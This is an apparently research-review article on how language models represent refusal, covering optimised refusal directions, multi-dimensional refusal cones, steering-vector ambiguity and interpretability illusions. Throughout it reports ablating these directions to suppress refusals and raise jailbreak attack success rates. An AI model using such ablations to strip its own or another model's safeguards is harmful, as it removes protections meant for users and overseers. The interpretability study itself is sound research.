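This limitation matters more for counting mechanisms than for testing whether the refusal direction is unique. The targets constrain the model's replies and not the vector, so r can point in a quite different direction from the difference in means. If it does and still passes the tests on new prompts, it is a real counterexample to the uniqueness claim. But all the directions that RDO finds, including those in the cones found by extending the method, are optimised for the same behaviour. Finding several might mean that there are several mechanisms or several ways of activating one, and failing to find more might only reflect the targets.

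### Reading a direction off the data or optimising it

Even with perfect targets, a direction optimised for an effect would be a different kind of evidence from one computed from activations. Arditi's team selected for the right effects among only the few candidates that the layers and closing tokens provide, so it was informative that any of them worked. RDO searches a space of thousands of dimensions for a vector with the right effects, so success in training is much less surprising. Testing the vector on new prompts shows that it doesn't depend on the training prompts, but not that the model normally uses the direction to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

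For example, a toy model might have two coordinates and refuse whenever they add up to more than 6. Harmful requests give (4, 3) and harmless ones give (1, 3), so the difference in means is (3, 0), which lies along the first axis. Ablating the second axis turns (4, 3) into (4, 0), and the model stops refusing. Adding three units along it turns (1, 3) into (1, 6), and the model starts refusing. Ablating it on harmless requests doesn't change the model's behavior, because the model already answers them. The second axis therefore satisfies all three of RDO's losses, even though its coordinate is 3 for every request and so carries no information about harm.

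Gradient descent can find a direction that controls refusal even though harmful requests don't change the activations along it. This can't happen with the difference in means, d, at the layer and token where it was computed, because the average harmful and harmless activations differ along d by definition. For any other unit vector r, the average gap between the two groups is d · r, which can be zero. To show that an optimised direction mediates refusal in the full sense, researchers therefore also need to check that harmful requests change the activations along it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed a subtler problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, where a direction found by gradient descent can change a model's output through a pathway that is normally dormant.

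The difference in means, d, also has a theoretical guarantee that RDO lacks. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives a proof based on earlier work by Nora Belrose. Suppose that later layers detect a concept by computing a weighted sum w · x of the activation's coordinates, and that researchers know only that this sum is higher on average when the concept is present, so w · d is positive. Adding d then raises the sum for every w that meets this condition, while adding a vector in any other direction would lower it for some such w. This makes the difference in means the safest choice for someone who doesn't know how later layers use the activations. RDO needs this guarantee less because its gradients come from those layers. That is probably why it can avoid some side effects, but it also makes the result depend on how well the losses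 describe refusal.

The losses also don't have to pick out a single best vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) point out in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that if some direction n doesn't affect later layers, adding v + n has the same effect as adding v, at least for small additions, so no test based on the output can tell the two vectors apart. Under the addition loss, r's component along n gets no gradient, so it depends on the random starting point. The ablation loss is more restrictive, because r also determines how much ablation removes from each activation.

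Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their argument on five traits, including formality and politeness, but not on refusal. Adding random orthogonal vectors to a steering vector made almost no difference to the replies. But in one case, two steering vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions (with a cosine of −0.54) also had similar effects, which may mean that neither had much effect.

The difference in means varies little with the choice of prompts. When Joad and colleagues recomputed a refusal direction from 100 random subsets of their prompts, its average cosine similarity with a fixed reference direction was 0.96. This stability doesn't prove that the direction is the right one, because averages tend to be stable even when they include things that don't matter for refusal. Optimised directions can vary more. Wollschläger and colleagues report high variance between runs when they add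 a loss that makes directions independent, and they train several candidates each time to compensate.

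## Is there a cone of refusal directions?

RDO returns one vector per run. Wollschläger and colleagues extended it to search for a region of the residual stream in which every direction mediates refusal. They call such a region a concept cone and call the extended method Refusal Cone Optimization (RCO). A cone would be stronger evidence against the uniqueness claim than a second direction, because it contains infinitely many directions, some of them at right angles to each other.

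### The shape of a cone

A cone is built from N basis vectors, b₁ to b_N, which all have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another (an orthonormal basis). It consists of every combination of them with non-negative coefficients, except the zero vector, which has no direction:

R_N = {λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0}, excluding 0

With one basis vector, the cone is a single direction. With two, it is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular rays. With three, it looks like the corner of a room. The basis vectors run along the three edges, and the walls and floor are two-dimensional cones. Mathematicians call such shapes polyhedral. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013) explains that polyhedral cones are exactly those that a finite set of vectors can generate.

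The imaginary model from earlier, which refuses when its two coordinates add up to more than 4, has a cone of this kind. Harmful requests give (3, 3) and harmless ones give (0, 0). Both axes pass the ablation and addition tests, and so does every direction between them, so the whole quarter-plane is a two-dimensional refusal cone. The direction (1, −1) is outside the cone because it needs a negative coefficient, and it fails both tests. The activation (3, 3) has no component along it, so ablation removes nothing and the model still refuses. Adding 4.2 units of it to (0, 0) gives about (3, −3), whose coordinates still add up to zero, so the model still answers.

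Wollschläger and colleagues require non-negative coefficients because negative ones could bring in opposing effects. Unlike a cone, a subspace contains every combination of the basis vectors, whatever the signs of the coefficients. A subspace that includes r must therefore include −r, and adding −r should make refusal less likely. A cone covers only a quarter of the directions in a two-dimensional subspace, and one thirty-second of those in a five-dimensional one. Ablating r has the same effect as ablating −r, so the ablation test can't distinguish a cone from its mirror image. It can still rule out directions whose coefficients have mixed signs, such as (1, −1).

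If the basis vectors didn't have to be orthogonal, the search could return five nearly identical copies of one good direction, which would form a five-dimensional but very narrow cone. Orthogonality forces the cone's edges to be 90 degrees apart. This width is more informative than the infinite number of directions in the cone, because a slightly tilted copy of a working direction will usually work too.

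### How RCO trains a cone

RCO starts from N random vectors. At each step it draws random directions from the current cone and applies RDO's three losses to each. It also applies them to the basis vectors themselves. If L(r) is RDO's total loss for a direction r, the loss for the cone is:

L(cone) = average of L(r) over the sampled directions + (1/N) Σ L(bᵢ)

The optimizer then moves all the basis vectors a small step against the gradient. This can disturb the right angles between them, which the standard Gram–Schmidt procedure restores. It keeps the first vector, subtracts from each later vector its components along the ones before it, and rescales the results to length 1.

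To sample a direction, RCO picks a random point on the part of the N-dimensional unit sphere where every coordinate is non-negative, and uses the coordinates as coefficients. Because the basis is orthonormal, the resulting vector also has length 1. Ablation depends only on a vector's direction, so Wollschläger and colleagues sample directions evenly. Choosing non-negative coefficients that add up to 1 and then rescaling the vector would oversample the edges of the cone. With two basis vectors, a small patch of directions next to an edge would get twice as many samples as an equal patch in the middle. With five, it would get about 56 times as many.

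Sampling evenly has the opposite drawback in larger cones: it almost never reaches the edges. In a two-dimensional cone, 44% of evenly sampled directions lie within 20 degrees of an edge, but in a five-dimensional cone fewer than 3% do. According to Wollschläger and colleagues, a cone also tends to fail first at its edges, because they are its boundary. The loss therefore includes a separate term for the basis vectors, which the team found made training more stable and raised the lowest success rates in the cone.

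After training, the team searches the last 20 bases for one in which every basis vector mediates refusal. If there isn't one, they keep the basis whose sampled directions work best under ablation. RCO therefore always returns a cone of the requested dimension, so further tests are needed to show whether its directions work.

### How many dimensions the cones have

Wollschläger and colleagues trained cones of increasing dimension on Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They sampled 256 directions from each cone, ablated them one at a time and measured the attack success rate for each. They report refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested.

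In higher-dimensional cones, more of the sampled directions did little to suppress refusal. At every size of Qwen 2.5, the lower end of the spread of success rates across the 256 directions fell markedly as the dimension increased. The larger cones therefore only approximate the paper's claim that "all directions in the cone mediate refusal". Even if all 256 sampled directions had worked, that would not have proved the claim, because if 1% of a cone's directions failed, there would be about an 8% chance of missing them all.

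The cones did better when the team added the sampled directions to activations on harmless prompts. Most directions caused refusals even in high-dimensional cones, although the addition loss had only a fifth of the ablation loss's weight in training. A model can therefore appear to have a larger cone under addition than under ablation, probably because a direction can cause refusals even if the model doesn't rely on it to refuse.

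Success rates fell more slowly as cone dimension increased in the larger Qwen 2.5 models. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models have a wider residual stream, which can hold more orthogonal refusal directions. The stream has 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one. They call this explanation plausible but did not test it. A five-dimensional cone uses only five of the 1,536 dimensions, so the smaller model has not run out of orthogonal directions. The two models also differ in ways other than width, and the smaller one was harder to control even with a single direction. A better test would vary the width while keeping the depth and training the same. On their Technical University of Munich project page, they state more firmly that larger models "exhibit higher cone dimension".

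### Trying several directions on each request

If all the directions in a cone had the same effect, trying several on one request would help little. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this with the four-dimensional cone of Gemma 2 2B. They sampled N directions, ablated each in turn, and counted only the most successful reply to each request. For comparison, they ablated a single RDO direction and generated N replies by temperature sampling, which picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

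For small N, the cone had a higher success rate than repeated sampling with one direction. The team concludes that different directions capture "distinct, complementary aspects of the refusal mechanism". For large N, the randomness of repeated attempts mattered more than the choice of direction.

The cone may score higher only because it produces more varied replies, since the best of several varied replies tends to score higher than the best of several similar ones. Ablating a different direction changes activations throughout the model, while temperature sampling only changes which tokens the model picks from the same probabilities. A useful control would be to sample directions from a narrow bundle around the single RDO direction. If they did as well as the cone, the benefit would come from variety and not from separate aspects of refusal.

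The team also repeated the experiment with cones of different dimensions. Success rose with dimension up to four and then levelled off. They think this is probably because Gemma 2 2B does not support a larger cone, and point out that the lowest success rates in its cones drop sharply at five dimensions. But they also say RCO could not find another basis vector that preserved the refusal properties, so the plateau may only reflect a failed search.

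### What counts as mediating refusal?

The results for Gemma 2 2B seem to conflict. Wollschläger and colleagues report cones of up to five dimensions in models including Gemma 2 2B, but they also suggest that it supports no more than four. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, they stated explicitly that the maximum for the Gemma 2 family may be four. Both numbers are defensible because the paper never sets a minimum success rate for a direction in a cone. Its definition of surgical ablation doesn't specify how many harmful prompts the model must start to answer.

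In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) adapted RCO from refusal to truth, using simple true and false statements. They asked models to judge each statement with "Yes" or "No", then measured how often ablating a direction made a correct answer wrong. The table gives the average percentage for directions sampled from cones of each dimension.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
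| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |

Gemma 2 2B has a two-dimensional cone for truth at a threshold of 90%, a three-dimensional one at 50%, and a five-dimensional one at 25%. Gemma 2 9B reaches five dimensions at all three thresholds. The finding that larger models support larger cones is therefore more reliable than the dimension assigned to any one model.

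Qwen 2.5 3B averages 45.1% in two dimensions and 78.9% in four. A good four-dimensional cone contains two-dimensional cones that should work about as well, so the low two-dimensional figure probably reflects a poor search. The dimension that researchers report therefore also depends on how well the optimisation went. Averages can also hide failing directions, and Yu and colleagues may have missed some of the worst ones because they drew the coefficients from a uniform distribution and then rescaled the vector, which oversamples the middle of the cone.

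A fixed threshold is also harder to meet in some models than in others. If a direction had to score 60 on JailbreakBench, the single RDO direction in Qwen 2.5 1.5B would not qualify, even though ablating it raises the score from 0.4 to 53.5. A threshold relative to the best single direction would avoid this, but it would depend on how good that direction was. The choice matters in practice because Ifebi and colleagues have since fit cones across languages, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) uses them as a reference for tracking fine-tuning.

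Another approach is to count the directions needed to control refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the size of the smallest subspace that reliably controls it. Control should improve as the subspace grows to that size, and then level off. They built subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, using three standard ways of summarising the differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

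In both models, one direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests. Adding one direction caused refusals, ablating one suppressed them, and using more brought little improvement. In Qwen 2.5 3B, ablating three or five directions made some replies incoherent, so those scores partly reflect damage to the model. But Wang and colleagues also found that the three methods produced distinct directions that controlled refusal comparably well.

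Wang's team counts how many directions are needed to control refusal, while Wollschläger's team counts how many orthogonal directions are available to control it. Their answers for the same Qwen model, one direction and a five-dimensional cone, are therefore compatible. In the imaginary model with two coordinates, for example, one direction is needed and two are available.

### A replication on Qwen 3

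Winninger tested whether the number of directions matters in the Qwen 3 reasoning models, and compared RCO with RFM-AGOP, a method that needs less compute. RFM-AGOP trains a classifier to separate activations on harmful prompts from those on harmless ones, then ranks directions by how rapidly the classifier's output changes along them. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, after removing one, three or five directions found by each method.

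| Model | RCO, 1 | RCO, 3 | RCO, 5 | RFM-AGOP, 1 | RFM-AGOP, 3 | RFM-AGOP, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67 | 72 | 72 | 77 | 75 | 96 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 76 | 78 | 79 | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 52 | 56 | 56 | 52 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 23 | 28 | 34 | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Qwen 3 14B | not run | not run | not run | 6 | 17 | 19 |

These figures measure something different from Wollschläger's box plots, because Winninger removed the directions together, whereas Wollschläger and colleagues sampled directions from a cone and ablated each one separately. A rise from one direction to five suggests that removing the first was not enough, but it doesn't show that each of the five would work alone.

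With RFM-AGOP, going from one direction to five raised the success rate by 21 percentage points in the smallest Qwen 3 model, 40 in the 4B model and 53 in the 8B model. This fits the idea that refusal occupies more dimensions in larger models. With RCO, the gains were only 3, 4 and 11 points. In Qwen 3 8B, five directions gave a success rate of 73% with RFM-AGOP and 34% with RCO, so the apparent size of the refusal subspace depends heavily on the search method. The RCO figures may understate how well RCO can work, because Winninger ran it on compressed models with their reasoning switched off.

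The results for the 14B model are harder to interpret. Removing five directions gave a success rate of only 19%, so refusal may occupy more than five dimensions or RFM-AGOP may have found poor directions. The model's general-knowledge score also fell. Winninger could not explain this but thinks it may be a limitation of the method. Winninger did not have enough computing power to try RCO on this model.

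As a control, Winninger removed random directions. Removing up to ten made no difference to refusal in the 8B and 14B models, so damage alone does not explain the gains there. In the 1.7B model, however, removing random directions raised the success rate from 22% to 45%, so damage may explain part of the effect.

Winninger also added each of the five RFM-AGOP directions to Qwen 3 8B's activations on harmless prompts. The first caused refusals. The second caused some but soon reduced the output to nonsense, the third and fourth had almost no effect, and the fifth had none. These directions therefore don't form a refusal cone in Wollschläger's sense, although removing them together suppresses refusal. In the Qwen 2.5 cones, by contrast, most directions could cause refusals, and ablation was the harder test. Winninger does not know whether the mismatch comes from an implementation error or from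 the shape of the refusal subspace. It may also come from the method, because RCO trains its directions to cause refusals, while RFM-AGOP only finds directions that distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

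## Could many working directions come from one mechanism?

Two orthogonal vectors can have exactly the same effect on a model. For example, if later layers respond only to the first coordinate of an activation, adding (1, 1) has the same effect as adding (1, −1). Similarly, the directions in a refusal cone might all work because each points partly along one direction that later layers respond to. Even a five-dimensional cone would then be compatible with a single mechanism.

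### A cone around one direction

Let g be a unit vector along the one direction to which later layers respond. To first order, meaning for additions small enough that the response is proportional to them, adding αr to the activations changes the log-odds of refusal by

change = c α (r · g)

where c is a positive constant and r · g is the cosine between the two unit vectors. Every vector with a positive cosine therefore raises refusal.

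Geometry limits how many orthogonal vectors can do this well. If r₁ to r_N are orthogonal unit vectors, the squares of g's components along them can't add up to more than g's squared length, which is 1:

(r₁ · g)² + … + (r_N · g)² ≤ 1

If N orthogonal vectors each have cosine δ with the same direction, then Nδ² ≤ 1, so N is at most 1/δ². This allows up to four vectors at a cosine of 0.5 and up to a hundred at 0.1.

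Five orthogonal unit vectors can each have a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.447, with g, which then lies in the middle of the cone they span. A unit vector in this cone has non-negative coefficients λ₁ to λ₅ whose squares add up to 1, and its cosine with g is (λ₁ + … + λ₅)/√5. The coefficients add up to at least 1, so every direction in the cone keeps at least 44.7% of g's effect. The table repeats this calculation for smaller cones. These figures illustrate the geometry and were not measured in any model.

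| Dimensions of the cone | Weakest direction's share of g's effect | Average direction's share | Signal along g left after ablating an edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 71% | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 58% | 87% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 85% | 75% |
| 5 | 45% | 84% | 80% |

The first three columns match three findings from Wollschläger and colleagues, none of which is evidence against a single direction. Most directions in their larger cones caused refusals, the weakest directions got worse as the dimension grew, and cones tended to fail first at their edges.

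The single-direction account can be tested. In the five-dimensional case, the vector with coefficients (1, 1, 1, 1, −1)/√5 lies outside the cone, but its cosine with g is 0.6, higher than that of any edge. If only g matters, such mixed-sign directions should cause refusals more reliably than the basis vectors that RCO trained. The cone would then be an arbitrary part of a round region centred on g.

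### Does the explanation survive ablation?

Ablation is harder to explain this way. Suppose a harmful request produces a signal of strength s along g, so that the activation is sg. Ablating a direction r whose cosine with g is δ leaves a signal of

s − (sδ)δ = s(1 − δ²)

At the edge of a five-dimensional cone, δ² is 0.2, so ablating that direction leaves 80% of the signal. Ablating a direction sampled evenly from the same cone removes 71% on average, so one mechanism has difficulty explaining the results mainly at the edges. If ablating an edge direction stops most refusals, something else must be contributing.

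Ablating r at every layer might help, but only if later layers amplify the signal. Repeating the ablation has no effect by itself, because the component along r is already zero. If each layer normally doubles the signal by writing back as much as it reads, ablation reduces the growth factor per layer from 2 to 1.8, and after ten layers the signal is 28% as strong as it would be without ablation.

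A threshold might also help explain why many directions work. If the model refuses when the signal is above 4.5 and a request gives a signal of 5, lowering it to 4 is enough to prevent refusal. But this works only for requests close to the threshold, so it is a poor explanation of success across a whole benchmark.

The third possibility is a constant offset. Suppose every prompt, harmful or not, has an extra component of 6 along r that adds nothing along g. A harmful request with a signal of 5 then has a total component of 8.2 along r, and removing it lowers the signal to 1.3. Most of that drop comes from the offset, so ablation is acting as a fixed subtraction. Affine concept editing sets the component to its harmless average instead of zero, which would keep the offset and leave 80% of the signal. If ablating a cone's edges suppressed refusal and the affine variant did not, the offset would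 be the likely reason.

All these calculations assume that harmful requests move activations along g itself. They may move them along some other direction m, at an angle θ to g. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, worked out what happens then. They study interchange interventions, which replace part of the activation on one input with the same part from another input. To first order, the effects of replacing orthogonal parts add up to the effect of replacing the whole activation. One part can still exceed the whole if the other parts push the output back. With a single readout direction g, the largest effect that any one direction can have, as a multiple of the whole, is

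½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

The direction halfway between m and g reaches this maximum. At 0 degrees the maximum is 1, and at 60 degrees it is 1.5.

Replacing a harmful request's component along r with the harmless average is an intervention of this kind, so the formula also limits ablation without an offset. The effects of a set of orthogonal directions can't add up to more than the same maximum. Five such directions can each remove at least half the signal only if the maximum is at least 2.5, which requires an angle of at least 75.5 degrees. Angles this large occur in Qwen 2.5 0.5B. On a task about film reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz predicted a maximum of 3.14 from the angle just before the output, about 79 degrees, and a trained direction reached 3.0.

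The angle between m and g is probably smaller than 75.5 degrees at the layers where RDO works. If it were that wide, adding or subtracting the difference in means, which points along m, would have only a quarter of the effect of using g. RDO can move towards g, so it should then do much better than the difference in means, but its advantage under subtraction was only 4 points on JailbreakBench. This is weak evidence, because success rates level off near their ceiling and RDO was trained on targets that the difference in means produced.

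Tanyel and Ayvaz also show that the training objective matters. Across fourteen models and almost all tasks, directions trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect just before the output than replacing the whole activation did. Changing only the objective, to target the natural effect, removed most of the excess. RDO's ablation and addition losses are also cross-entropies, so they can reward a direction for affecting refusal more than the harmful request itself does.

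### Hundreds of vectors for writing code

The most extreme collection of interchangeable vectors is for writing code rather than refusal. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Jacob G-W (2024) started from a vector of length 7 that made a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen chat model answer in Python when added at layer 8. G-W then used gradient descent to search for new vectors that produced similar activations at layer 16 on a single prompt. After each step, the procedure removed any overlap with the vectors already found, so all were orthogonal.

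The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, and the search found 1,558 vectors before their length shrank to zero. Roughly the first 800 mostly produced code, some of it in languages other than Python. Many of the later ones produced ordinary refusals.

The new vectors had a length of about 20, much longer than the original. When Jacob G-W shortened several of them to 7, they no longer made the model write code, and it refused the prompt as usual. Averages mostly failed too. The average of two vectors sometimes produced code, but the average of the first 20 vectors produced only a refusal.

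A single direction g could explain all 800 vectors, but only if almost all of the original vector were irrelevant to its effect. By the bound above, 800 orthogonal vectors can share a cosine of at most 0.035 with g, so at length 20 each would extend only 0.7 along g. For the original vector to have the same effect at length 7, its cosine with g would have to be about 0.1. A vector of length 0.7 along g should then work as well as any of them.

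The failed averages count against this simple account. If the response were proportional to the component along g, the average of several working vectors would work as well as they do, because averaging preserves that component. One commenter pointed out that averaging n orthogonal vectors of equal length divides the length by √n, so an average of eight has a length of about 7, at which single vectors also failed. When Jacob G-W multiplied the averages by √n to restore their length, the model produced code again. The response therefore seems to depend non-linearly on the vector's length.

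Commenters and Jacob G-W considered several explanations. The model might store a common concept, such as code, in many redundant directions. Each vector might promote a different token that often appears in code. Or the vectors might be artificial inputs unlike anything the model normally produces, as their length suggests.

Another commenter tested whether the vectors converge at a later layer. On a question about feeding a cat, activations steered with different code vectors were very similar by layer 16, while activations steered with random vectors were not. Layers 9 to 16 were turning orthogonal inputs into nearly the same output. The search had trained the vectors to do this on one other prompt, so the convergence was not confined to the training prompt. Many orthogonal vectors can therefore trigger a single mechanism even when no single direction g explains them to first order.

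The refusal directions have stronger support than the code vectors because they work at the length of the difference in means, rather than at three times the original length, and because they also work under ablation, which the code experiment did not try.

### Why outputs cannot identify a steering vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath give a general proof of the ambiguity in the opening example. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the model's output scores change with each coordinate of the activation. To first order, adding αv changes the scores by αJv. If a vector n satisfies Jn = 0, it belongs to the null space of J, and

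J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

Adding any multiple of n to v leaves the output unchanged, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v. Testing more prompts rules out some of these vectors only if adding n changes the output on at least one of those prompts.

The proof requires a null space, and its size in real models is uncertain. A vocabulary contains many more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so J could in principle respond to every direction, leaving no null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the null space from activations on 200 prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations varied appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions, but 200 activations can't span more than 200 dimensions. The estimate also measures where activations vary, whereas the null space consists of directions that later layers don't respond to. Adding a direction along which activations never vary may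 still have a large effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the two spaces coincide.

The measured output scores suggest that the orthogonal vectors often lie outside the null space. Adding an orthogonal vector of matched length to a steering vector shifted the scores 54% to 84% as much as steering itself had in Llama, depending on the trait, and 85% to 105% as much in Qwen 2.5 3B. A vector in the null space would not have shifted them at all. Yet the orthogonal vectors hardly changed the trait that the classifiers measured.

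Adding a random orthogonal vector to a working one is also a weaker test than replacing the working one. The sum v + n still contains all of v, so it should keep v's effect on the trait even if v is the only direction that controls it. The basis vectors of Wollschläger's cones pass the stricter test, since each works alone and is orthogonal to the others. The null-space argument can explain this only if, as in the single-readout account, the basis vectors share a component that matters and differ in components that don't, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do.

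### Interpretability illusions

Makelov and colleagues use the term "interpretability illusion" for controlling a model through a normally dormant pathway, and demonstrate it in a network with three hidden numbers. For an input x, the hidden activation is (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second number plus the third, so it equals x. The first number is disconnected because it doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant because it is always zero, although changing it would change the output. Only the third carries the input to the output.

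The direction r = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected and dormant numbers. Copying the component along r from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. The component along r differs between the two runs only because the disconnected number does, but copying it also changes the dormant number, which affects the output.

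The same network shows how an illusion could pass RDO's tests. Let harmfulness x be 5 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and let the model refuse when the output exceeds 3. Ablating r changes the harmful activation from (5, 0, 5) to (2.5, −2.5, 5), which lowers the output to 0 and stops the refusal. The ablation leaves harmless activations unchanged. Adding 5r to a harmless activation raises the output to about 7 and causes a refusal. Harmful requests also have a larger component along r than harmless ones, so checking for that difference would not expose the illusion. The third axis passes the same tests, so this model has two orthogonal refusal directions but only one normal path to refusal.

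Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, using sentences in which it must identify which of two people receives an object. They trained a direction to carry information about the order of the names. Inside an MLP, patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching along the direction without its disconnected part reduced the preference by only 13.5%, and replacing the MLP's entire hidden activation made it 8% stronger. In contrast, patching along a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, reversing it on average, and by 127.5% without the part that had no effect on the relevant attention heads.

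They argue that the residual stream is less prone to illusions because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token passes through it, so no normal path can bypass the patch. They also found no part of the stream that is unused by all later components. This is somewhat reassuring about RDO, which works in the stream. But the argument rules out strictly disconnected directions more convincingly than dormant ones, and a direction can be connected to later components and still be irrelevant to refusal.

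Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They mainly argue that a genuine representation may overlap with a null space, because the natural variation of activations need not avoid directions that have no effect on the next step. To show this, they split the third axis of the small network, which both sides accept as genuine, into a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't. Patching only the part that affects the output from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so by the test, the genuine direction would count as an illusion.

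That figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives an output of 5. But rescaling the corresponding part of the illusory direction also gives 5, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Overlap with a null space is therefore a poor criterion by itself, as Wu and colleagues say. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the small network's coordinates makes the illusory direction the genuine one.

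Wu and colleagues also doubt the GPT-2 evidence because the MLP direction changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this signal, so one that consistently removes about half the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. The dispute matters less for refusal, where the interventions change most of the replies. But the concern about the patched activation (3, 2, 1) still applies to refusal. That activation never occurs on any ordinary input, and we can learn little about normal processing from an intervention that works only by creating such activations.

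### Parasite features

In the small network, both halves of the illusory direction concern the same quantity. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learned intervention can also combine unrelated directions. A parasite feature links a direction that separates inputs by some property to one that steers the output, although the model does not use the first to control the second. The steering direction need not be dormant, since the model may use it for other inputs.

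In their deliberately absurd example, the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. English has no such rule, and Pythia 1B, the model they used, does not follow one, but they trained an intervention that made it appear to. The intervention used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new coordinates for the activations and then swaps one coordinate between two inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear change of coordinates exists whenever both directions exist and the inputs form groups that are compact and far enough apart.

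In a more realistic case, two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, the learned feature seemed to represent the carried one, and swapping it changed the answer by ten. But removing the whole two-dimensional plane the method found only lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model could add without it.

These results apply only partly to RDO. The successful interventions used a flexible change of coordinates, which can read information along one direction and write it along another, whereas RDO has to read and write along the same vector r. This is closer to a rotation, and rotations did not reliably produce either parasite feature. The risk is smaller but not zero, because Sutter and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for rotations, under stricter conditions.

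The addition test can't rule this out, because it doesn't use anything from the input. Ablation does use the input, but ablating a single refusal direction isn't enough either, even though it stops refusals and so seems to provide the check that exposed the carry feature. In the example with harmfulness, ablating r alone stops the refusal, but ablating the plane that contains the disconnected and dormant numbers turns (5, 0, 5) into (0, 0, 5), and the model still refuses. Ablating the plane erases both numbers without letting one disturb the other. In a real model, researchers would first have to find the two parts of r, which is much harder.

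### Controls for an optimised direction

Researchers can reduce these doubts with several controls, each aimed at a different problem:

- Natural norms. The direction should work when the push is no larger than the shift that harmful requests normally cause along it. Using the full length of the difference in means does not guarantee this. If its cosine with r is 0.2, harmful requests shift activations along r by only a fifth of that length.
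- Activity on ordinary inputs. Harmful and harmless requests should differ along the direction without any intervention, and activations after ablation should stay within the range that ordinary prompts produce.
- Transfer to new prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues already test on separate benchmarks, but a direction that borrows its effect from g would transfer too.

Researchers could also test the single-readout account directly. They could estimate g by averaging the gradient of the refusal log-odds over many prompts, subtract from each cone direction its component along g, and repeat the interventions with the resulting vectors scaled to the original length. If only g matters, these vectors should have almost no effect. Wollschläger and colleagues instead trained directions for representational independence, which requires that ablating one direction not change the activations' alignment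 with the other in later layers.

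## Are orthogonal refusal directions independent of each other?

The basis vectors of a refusal cone are orthogonal, which might suggest that each controls refusal separately from the others. At the point of ablation, the algebra supports this. Let r and v be unit vectors with r · v = 0. Ablating v turns the activation x into x − (x · v) v, whose dot product with r is

r · (x − (x · v) v) = r · x − (x · v)(r · v) = r · x

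Ablating v therefore leaves the component along r unchanged. If r and v had a cosine similarity of 0.5, removing 3 units along v would also reduce the component along r by 1.5 units.

### How later layers link orthogonal directions

The next layer computes its output from the altered activation, and that output may have a different component along r. Let F(x) be everything the layer adds to the stream, and let x′ be the activation after ablating v. After the layer, the component along r differs from its normal value by

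r · F(x′) − r · F(x)

This is zero only if what the layer writes along r doesn't depend on what it reads along v, and r and v being orthogonal doesn't guarantee that.

For example, suppose a layer adds the first coordinate to the second whenever the first is positive. Normally it turns (3, 4) into (3, 7). Ablating the first axis gives (0, 4), so the layer adds nothing and the second coordinate ends at 4 instead of 7. Ablating the second axis leaves the first coordinate at 3. One direction can therefore depend on another without the reverse being true.

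Wollschläger and colleagues attribute this indirect influence to the network's non-linear transformations, but a linear layer could also produce it. Non-linearity makes the influence vary between prompts. In the example, if the first coordinate were −3, the layer would add nothing with or without the ablation, so the two axes would look independent.

Researchers usually ablate v at every layer, which keeps the component along v at zero, but the component along r can still change at each layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), which follows a concept's direction from layer to layer, gives some idea of how often early changes carry forward. In 37 of 42 cases, ablating the concept's directions in shallower layers changed how much of the concept could be recovered at the deepest one. Orthogonal refusal directions might interact less often, because directions for a single concept are especially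 likely to be linked.

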